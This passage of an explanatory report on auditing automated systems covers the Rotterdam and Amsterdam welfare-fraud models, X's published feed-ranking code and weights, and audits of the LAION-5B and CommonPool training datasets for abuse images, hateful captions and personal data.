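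They offered other researchers the artificial dataset, which a statistical model had generated to imitate the real one. It did not reproduce every pattern, and altered data can distort an audit, but most results came out similar. A student thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, used this framework to test ways of reducing the disparities, again without real fraud labels. Rotterdam could have generated such a dataset itself and released it in place of the histograms. That would have allowed most of the tests at far less risk to recipients, although outsiders would have had to trust the city to generate it properly.

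### Rotterdam's reply

Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had also indicated bias. It had changed which variables the model used four times before abandoning it in 2021. The city now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some Dutch-born residents also read and write poorly.

The city stopped using the model two years before the journalists' results came out, so those results were not the cause. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) mentions two critical reports from early 2021, one by the city's internal auditors and one by the Rotterdam Court of Audit. It also sets out plans for a successor that would use techniques that could explain an individual's score. The city would train it only on people selected at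 random, which would have removed the influence of tips and themed campaigns from the training data.

The city disputed the word "fraud". In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), it wrote that the model had selected people for re-examination, a periodic interview that mostly corrects mistakes, and that fraud investigations always start from a concrete tip or signal. The distinction is fair as a description of the model's purpose, and the training labels did combine honest errors with deliberate cheating. It is weaker evidence that selection was harmless. The city's own assessment called a re-examination fairly burdensome for the person concerned, and Braun and colleagues describe cases that led to home visits and benefit cuts.

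By the time of that letter in September 2023, Rotterdam had paused work on the successor. In July, the Dutch data protection authority had warned the city about its use of algorithms, as PONT Data&Privacy's *AP slams municipality of Rotterdam for fraud detection* (2023) reported.

### Amsterdam runs the tests itself

In early 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for similar material, and the city complied at once. The city was preparing to try out Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications, and had worked hard to make it fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the model worked and how the journalists tested it.

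Normally a caseworker reads each application and decides whether to pass it to an investigator. Smart Check was meant to take over that decision. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and marked an application as "investigation-worthy" if the score exceeded 0.56. The city had trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

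Gender and nationality were not inputs, so the Rotterdam method of changing one attribute would have revealed nothing about them. Any bias had to come through other inputs that differed between groups. To find it, an auditor needed to know the gender and nationality of real applicants and whether their applications had warranted investigation.

European data-protection law prevented the city from handing over those records, so the journalists designed the analyses, the city ran them on its own data, and the journalists received only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many applicants the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly passed and wrongly passed. This gave the journalists the error rates that Rotterdam had withheld.

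The totals for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

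The first three measures show a bias against foreign nationals, and the last shows a bias against the Dutch. The figures also imply that about 60% of the foreign applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. When groups differ in this way, a model that ever flags people wrongly cannot equalise all four measures between them. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

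### Reweighting, and what happened in the pilot

On that measure, the first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreign nationals than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and warranting investigation, and in a new test the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

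Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that this was a solution and warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had already told the city in March 2022 to drop the project. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

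Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the pilot during the spring and summer of 2023, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men.

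The extra investigations probably occurred because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, given how many of the training cases were investigation-worthy. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple cause for the reversed bias.

Amsterdam's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a milder account. It states that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first claim is hard to check, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and left the city with no parallel results to compare. The second may well be right, because the pilot was too small to prove the bias or rule it out. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That 3.3-point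 gap is within the margin of error for groups of that size. (These figures are invented, apart from the 22%.)

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Some of the staff had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions, according to its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

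The outside audit found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the reweighting had made this worse. After publication, a spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The journalists could run any test on Rotterdam's model at any time, but in Amsterdam the city ran the tests. Every new question about outcomes had to go through the city, and the journalists could not verify the answers. Amsterdam failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its published bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and found that the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports, but an honest mistake in the city's calculations could still have gone unnoticed.

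### Other Dutch systems since then

The two cities' models were more sophisticated than what many municipalities had been using. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* covers the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and script that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades to score benefit recipients. The journalists obtained it and reconstructed its calculations. The trade publication Computable reported that the data protection authority has since demanded explanations from five municipalities in the Utrecht area that kept using it.

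For most other systems, outsiders can only read descriptions. Dutch authorities list algorithms in a public register. In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, Bagchi (2025) used the register and other public documents to study privacy compliance in the ten largest municipalities. The entry for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, shows that such descriptions may be unreliable. Amsterdam last changed it in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use, but the entry still contains the city's pre-pilot claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally.

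*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) proposes guidance on which documents about algorithms Rotterdam should release by default and which it should redact. This may make the outcomes of requests for the underlying files more predictable.

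## X: publishing the code of a recommendation system

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has voluntarily published much of the code behind its main feed, so outsiders can read it without negotiating for access, as journalists did for about a year to get Rotterdam's model. Users see this "For You" feed first when they open the app. A learned system picks the posts, including many from accounts the user does not follow. By August 2026, outsiders could read the ranking formula with X's own numbers in it and run a small version of the model, but they could not run the model that ranks the real feed.

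### The releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter first published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Fortune (2023), Musk presented the release as a way to settle suspicions of "shadow banning" (hiding people's posts without telling them) and to get volunteers to improve the algorithm. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the code highly redacted and incomplete, but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. By September 2025 the repository (online code folder) also covered the notifications that recommend posts, according to X's README (a description file).

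On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish a new algorithm within seven days, including the code that selects advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X released the code in a new repository on 20 January (PPC Land, 2026). The repository's README records an update on 15 May, almost four months later, that added code for classifying content and placing ads, along with a small trained model that outsiders can run (X, 2026).

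In July Musk said that X would open its entire codebase, without exceptions, after a security review. He also said that X would invite third parties to check that the running system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

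The release of 13 August 2026 was the most informative. It made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and included the numbers that determine how much each kind of reaction counts. It still omitted part of the codebase. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X described the release as the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline.

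In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. Anyone using the August numbers now would first have to check whether X has updated the published files.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

When someone opens the app, the system loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another, called Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers, multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

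A first set of filters removes duplicate posts, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. Phoenix then predicts how the user would react to each remaining post. This part of Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. The README from May lists 15 predicted reactions, from liking a post to reporting it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

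The system multiplies the probability of each reaction by a number that X has chosen for it, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (reaction weight × probability of the reaction)

These reaction weights are settings that X's staff can edit. They are different from the model's own weights, which produce the probabilities.

The system then adjusts the scores. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. (These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts ranked higher.) The system can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around 15th place, and it spreads out similar posts.

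The 50 highest-ranked posts go to a second filter, which looks for spam, violence and other content that X restricts. Up to 35 of the posts reach the feed. Finally, the advertising module may reorder posts so that ads appear only next to suitable ones.

### A ranking example with the August 2026 weights

Suppose the candidate posts for one user include a holiday photo from an account she follows and a provocative political post from a stranger. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the reaction weights used below, which come from the release of 13 August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out all other reactions.

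| Reaction | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Political post: probability | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Sum | | | 0.098 | | 0.143 |
| After the 0.75 for strangers | | | 0.098 | | 0.107 |

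The political post ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. But the order would reverse if the model predicted a 0.03% chance of a report instead of 0.02%, which would lower the political post's score to 0.090. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for some posts by people who follow each other. With that bonus, the photo would score 0.158 and rank first.

An outsider with the August files can do all of this arithmetic. But the order depends on whether the model predicts 0.02% or 0.03%, and getting that number requires the production model.

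Within a day, people misinterpreted the report weight. They divided it (234) by the like weight (0.5) and began to claim that a single report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August X's developers added an explanation to the code that the weights apply to the probability that a particular viewer will react, not to the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small report weight would have had practically no effect.

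### What researchers learned from the code

Soon after the 2023 release, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He found a system for predicting engagement of the kind most large platforms use. He thought Twitter's most important disclosure was the formula with its reaction weights, which no major platform had published before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it adjusted them often and stored them outside the code.

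He learned from the formula that negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. The formula also seemed to ignore how long people spend on a post, which he welcomed because people linger over trashy content that they would never share. But the August 2026 formula adds 0.004 points for each second the model predicts the user will spend on a post, so in theory 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

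Narayanan also found that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He warned that this does not necessarily mean the posts reach two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post, and those viewers' reactions change later scores, so the final effect could be smaller or larger, and only Twitter could measure it.

The January 2026 release disappointed researchers because it lacked the reaction weights included in the first release. X had removed them "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the releases gave a pretence of transparency and that outsiders could not really use them for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks,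 had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the 2023 system ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one relies on predictions. This contradicts Narayanan's account, in which the 2023 formula already multiplied predicted probabilities. More importantly, X says it has removed every hand-designed input and now uses the transformer to make predictions from each user's history. That supports Thickstun's complaint that more of the decision now happens inside a neural network.

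The August release addressed part of this criticism and is most useful for understanding shadow banning. X applies two sets of visibility rules, and a post has to pass 26 more checks to reach people who don't follow its author than to reach those who do. One of these checks uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Antipov points out that this explains how a post can keep getting reactions from its author's regular audience while new views suddenly stop.

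### What is still missing

X has never published its training data, the records of what users saw and how they reacted. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here, because changing a model's training data usually affects its behavior more than changing the algorithm does. He also thinks Twitter could not have released the data or the trained models without violating users' privacy. The model X added in May 2026 has only two layers, and outsiders cannot tell how closely its predictions match the full model's.

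X has gradually released more of its safety components. In 2023 Twitter left out even the training code for most of the models that detect rule violations, because it feared that people would use the code to evade those models. The 2026 releases include much more, but X has withheld the prompts for its AI content classifier and blanked out several severity cut-offs.

| Missing | What outsiders cannot check |
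|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned a skew from past behaviour on the platform |
| Trained weights of the production model | Why a given user saw a given post; whether the model scores some groups' posts lower |
| Live settings, including those in experiments | Which reaction weights applied to a given user on a given day |
| Classifier prompts and some safety rules | Whether X labels similar posts as spam or abuse in the same way |
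| The advertising auction | Why a user sees one advertiser's message and not another's |

Privacy explains the first gap and perhaps the second, but it does not have to prevent testing. X could run researchers' analyses on its own data, as Amsterdam did, and share the results, such as how the production model scores posts by different political groups.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

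The comparison that exposed the changed threshold in the rent-allowance example doesn't work for X. Without the production model, the published code cannot generate the feed a user should have received, so auditors have nothing to compare the actual feed with.

Some features of the code allow a weaker test. According to JOPR, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes the feed. Someone could refresh many times and check whether the selection changes more after three minutes. If it didn't, that would be a reason to doubt that X runs the published code. Even if the selection did change more, X might still be using a different report weight or a rule that favours certain accounts.

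In August, X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where users can download a summary of the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month. The summary lets users see whether a label may have limited their reach, but it isn't an independent check on X because X produces it.

Inspectors with access to X's servers could settle whether the published code matches what the company runs, and cryptographic proof of which model ran might one day do so without a visit. Musk promised third-party checks in July, but it is unclear whether anyone has made the promised comparison. Pensler mentions in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers looked at the code before the August release, but reading the code does not show what the servers run. Any comparison would also need repeating, because X can change a setting at any time, as the October announcement shows.

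### Does publication help spammers?

The main objection to publishing a ranking system is that spammers and propagandists can use it to manipulate the rankings. If copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, someone who wants attention has an obvious reason to arrange for links to be copied many times. X evidently took this risk seriously in January, when it withheld the weights.

Narayanan replied in 2023 that the risk of manipulation is not, in principle, an argument against transparency, because platforms can detect it and make their ranking harder to manipulate. He added that this would be difficult for a company that had let so many engineers go, and that it was too early to tell whether the release had helped anyone game the system.

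The formula gives X some protection. A thousand fake accounts copying a link do not add 20 points each, because the score depends on what the model predicts a particular viewer will do. According to X's comments in the code, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so a group that organises mass reports in a chat should have less effect. As JOPR rightly cautions, coordinated reports could still influence the model's training or X's moderation, and the published formula does not cover either.

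The objection is stronger for the safety classifiers than for the reaction weights. A spammer who knows the exact cut-off and can run the classifier at home can reword a message until it passes. Knowing the reaction weights helps much less, since writing something that people want to share is still hard. X currently publishes the weights and hides some of the cut-offs, which roughly follows this distinction. The disadvantage is that users whose posts a classifier has wrongly labelled can now read the rule but can't test whether X applied it correctly.

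### Measuring the feed from outside

Researchers can also study the feed without its code, by observing what it shows people and how it affects them. In 2023, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya of the Paris School of Economics and her colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. They surveyed participants before and after, and used a browser extension to collect what appeared in participants' feeds.

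The results were published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), people assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news media lower. Because assignment was random, the effect cannot be explained by differences between people who prefer one feed and people who prefer the other.

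Participants who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed hardly changed their views or the accounts they followed, so switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect. A likely reason is that a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, and the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed. Narayanan said no code release could reveal this kind of feedback between users and algorithm.

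The experiment cannot show why the feed leaned the way it did. Someone at the company might have favoured conservative posts. But a formula that rewards predicted replies could have the same result without any political rule, if activists' posts draw more replies than news reports do. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the feed's misalignment with values to tensions in engagement itself. An auditor would need the production model and the settings used at the time to distinguish between the two explanations.

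The findings also describe the 2023 system, before X moved to the ranking model in the current repository. Repeating the experiment would show whether the effect persists, but outsiders would again have to recruit thousands of users. X could run the same comparison on its own users with little effort. Under Musk, Twitter dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and largely shut down the data connection researchers had relied on. Restricted access for researchers was among the grounds for the EU's €120 million fine, which LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days* dates to December 2025.

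## LAION-5B: auditing a public training dataset

LAION, a German nonprofit, published training data, which X has never done for its ranking model despite publishing the code. In 2022 LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web images with captions. It left most of the model-building to others, who trained image generators on parts of the list, including the popular Stable Diffusion. Anyone could search the list to see what Stable Diffusion had learned from, without asking the model's developers.

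### How LAION built the list

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a largely automatic selection process. LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. It dropped pairs with very short captions or very small image files. Then it used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to turn each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the two lists were on a scale with a maximum of 1. LAION discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images.

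This step checks only whether a caption fits its image, so an offensive caption can pass easily if it matches an offensive image. LAION used separate filters for illegal content. It left in material that was merely offensive and scored how likely each image was to be unsafe for work, so that users could decide what to exclude.

Each record in LAION-5B holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, but not the image itself. To train a model, a developer runs a program that downloads the images from the sites that host them.

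Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the dataset for anything but academic research, but they also argued for publishing it. OpenAI and Google had built similar datasets, of 400 million to 6.6 billion pairs, and released none of them, so outside researchers could not search the data for the causes of a model's bad behaviour.

### What an auditor can do with links

The release includes the captions, so an auditor can search them without downloading any images. The image addresses show which websites the material came from. To examine the images, the auditor has to download them from those sites, as a developer would. This gets harder every year because sites close, delete pictures or block automated visitors. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel, lead author of a Stanford study, told Hendrix (2023) that about 30% of the links the researchers checked in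 late 2023 were already dead.

A developer who trained a model in 2022 therefore used images that a later auditor cannot get. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than others because people work to get them taken down. Their removal is good for the victims, but it means a late audit will probably understate how much abuse material the models were trained on.

The image at a web address can also change. In early 2023, LAION computed a fingerprint for each image, a short code derived from the file, so that users could check whether they had downloaded the original. These fingerprints were later important for cleaning the dataset.

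### Hateful captions

In 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe reported pornography and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs that preceded LAION-5B. LAION responded by improving the labels for inappropriate content in LAION-5B.

Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the problem grew with the dataset. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that made up the two datasets, 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A language classifier separately estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aimed at a particular target, or aggressive. The researchers counted a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

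The captions they counted made up 0.298% of LAION-400M and 0.344% of LAION-2B-en. The paper's headline figure is a rise of about 12%, a cautious estimate that compares the top of the first figure's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. The figures themselves differ by 15%, a rise from about 30 captions in 10,000 to about 34. LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion captions, so 0.344% is about 8 million.

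The absolute figures depend heavily on the classifier. It gave a 90% probability of being hateful to a partisan headline about government spending and illegal immigrants, which some readers would call ordinary politics. The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable because the same classifier scored both, but it does not prove that size caused the difference. LAION had also lowered its minimum similarity score from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

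The audit also tested LAION's safety score, which is based on the image alone. Among the images that a developer would keep for training under LAION's recommended cut-off, 0.24% had a caption that the classifier flagged as hateful. Some of these captions were violent sexual remarks about women, paired with harmless pictures.

Birhane and colleagues could not afford to download and analyse all the images, so they studied a sample of captions. They point out that assembling such a dataset takes fewer resources than auditing it.

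*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a comparison in which switching the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their race skew. The paper's annotations of LAION-400M are openly released, so other auditors can build on them.

### Matches with known abuse images

In 2023, someone told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, that LAION-5B seemed to contain problematic content and that nobody had acted on their warnings. Thiel's team there began investigating around September. Rumours of child sexual abuse material in the dataset had circulated for some time, but people could not legally search for it, and anyone who came across it would have had to report it.

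The team avoided this problem by never viewing or downloading the images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team relied mainly on tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compare an image's fingerprint with databases of known abuse images. The researchers reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

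*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside bodies validated 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*). The researchers examined more than 32 million entries and thought the validated number was probably a significant undercount (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

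The team had picked the 32 million entries most likely to contain such material, about half a percent of LAION-5B. The rest of the dataset should contain far less of it per million entries, so multiplying 1,008 by 200 would overestimate the total. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

### Withdrawal and a cleaned release

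LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg's reporters rather than from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. Computer security researchers normally warn the people responsible first so that they can fix a fault before it becomes public, and LAION had a good argument that Stanford should have done the same. But messages on LAION's public chat server, quoted by 404 Media, show that its leaders knew in 2021 that such material might be in their datasets. Thiel thought LAION could have filtered out every known image if it had worked with a child-protection organisation while collecting the data.

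Cleaning the dataset was harder than Thiel had expected. If LAION deleted a few thousand links to abuse images and published the new version, anyone with the old one could compare the two and get a list of those links.

LAION (2024) described how it had cleaned the dataset when it released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. Two child-protection organisations, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, supplied over 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images and links. LAION compared these, and others from Thiel, with the fingerprints it had computed in early 2023, so its staff did not have to open any links. It removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. It also removed tens of millions of other entries, so anyone comparing the versions would find the illegal entries mixed in with harmless ones.

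Some of the other deletions concerned privacy. Human Rights Watch had sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links but removed all those it found in the dataset.

LAION said that 2,236 was an upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners, and that this refuted claims of many thousands. The upper bound is reasonable, but it doesn't refute those claims, because the databases contain only images that the organisations already know about. LAION also concluded that about 1,228 of the links were very likely dead, since Stanford had found only 1,008 live ones. But Stanford had checked only a small part of the dataset, so some of the 1,228 may have been live links that it never tested.

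Re-LAION-5B has 5.5 billion image-text pairs. It is free, but users now have to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This makes access closer to vetted researcher access, although LAION does not describe checking what applicants write.

### What LAION could not take back

LAION could withdraw its own files but had no control over other people's copies. It urged everyone to delete or clean the old dataset. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that such datasets are hard to clean or stop because no central authority hosts the actual data.

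The trained models were a bigger problem, because deleting a link does not change the weights of a model that has already learned from the image. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in December 2023, and people could run them at home. His report recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing versions without safety measures. Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time of the Re-LAION release, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal made the model harder to find but did not affect existing copies.

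It is also unclear how much the abuse images contributed to the models' capabilities. A model trained on legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. The Stanford report acknowledged this and judged only that the abuse images likely had some further influence. Measuring that influence would require training the same model with and without the images, or tracing individual outputs to the training data. Developers of some fully open language models have begun to make such tracing possible.

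### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, became public in April 2023. It contains 12.8 billion image links with captions, also from Common Crawl. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the time of CommonPool's main privacy audit. CommonPool's creators warned that it very likely contained sensitive data, and supplied a tool that blurs faces as users download the images.

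For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal information, then checked the results by hand because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition.

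To estimate how many résumés the dataset contains, the researchers searched a sample of one thousandth of it for words such as "curriculum vitae". They could still download 3,634 of the matching images, and 805 of these showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, they found a public profile or news item that agreed with the document on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. This suggests that the full dataset contains about 168,000 documents that could be matched in this way, and the researchers give a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the documents in the sample disclosed a disability, the result of a background check or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

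To test the blurring, they ran a second face detector on 100,000 random entries and checked the differences by hand. The first detector had missed every face in 854 images of real people. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 109 million such images. Most of the missed faces were tiny, under 400 square pixels, so a stranger could recognise far fewer people than that figure suggests. Users can also switch the blurring off and use its coordinates to locate the faces.

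Of the 12.8 million links, 21.4% no longer worked, although all had worked two years earlier. In about a fifth of these cases, the website refused access. Some owners had evidently decided to block automated visitors, but the captions, including any names in them, remain in the published list.

Hong and colleagues regard their totals as minimums, since they searched mainly in English and could miss documents that lacked the expected words. They could not say which commercial models had been trained on CommonPool, because companies often do not disclose their training data.

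### Does publishing a dataset do more harm than good?

LAION answered complaints about harmful content by saying that it offered only links to public pages. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the hosting website was responsible. This defence is weak because a searchable list with captions makes pictures on obscure pages easy to find, and the download program copies them onto the disks of everyone who uses the list. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset without extraordinary precautions had abuse images in their possession. PetaPixel quotes him as saying that a scrape of the entire internet needed far more rigorous attention before anyone published it.

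Publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone will audit it, either. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images of minors that the Centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. That is roughly one image in a thousand. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

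Closed datasets probably have similar faults that outsiders cannot find. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and said his team could study this one only because its makers had been open about their training data.

Amazon later scanned material it had gathered for a closed training dataset and, in 2025, sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse images, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon said it had removed the images before training, which is better than what happened with LAION-5B. But it gave NCMEC almost no information about where the images came from, so investigators could do nothing with the reports. It also said its deliberately broad scan produced a high percentage of false positives. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many reports were correct, whereas an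 outside organisation confirmed 1,008 abuse images in LAION-5B.

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, describes how newspapers and a Senate press release took 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. According to Amazon, none of the reports concerned AI-generated images, but the public misunderstood them for six months.

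Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan their training data and have reported suspected material. Meta and Anthropic said they scan theirs, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. The public has no independent evidence for these statements, though they may all be true.

Public audits can also discourage openness. LAION faced a scandal because it had published its data, while companies that published nothing avoided one. Thiel noted in 2023 that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data. The training data summaries that EU and Californian law now require are unlikely to make up for this, because they describe a dataset only in general terms and nobody can use them to check individual images.

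The Re-LAION process suggests a way to check training data for abuse images without publishing the dataset. A company could give a child-protection organisation the fingerprints of its training images, and the organisation could compare them with those of known abuse images and publish the number of matches. Outsiders would then have a figure that did not come from the company. This method would not work for résumés or hateful captions, because no database of known examples exists for them. Hong's and Birhane's teams had to read the data to find those.

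## OLMo and Apertus: language models released with data and code

LAION published training data but had no control over the models that others trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo language models with their training data and code. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus on similar terms. With fully open models like these, outsiders can investigate where a behaviour came from, which they can rarely do with weights alone.

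### What Ai2 and the Swiss team publish

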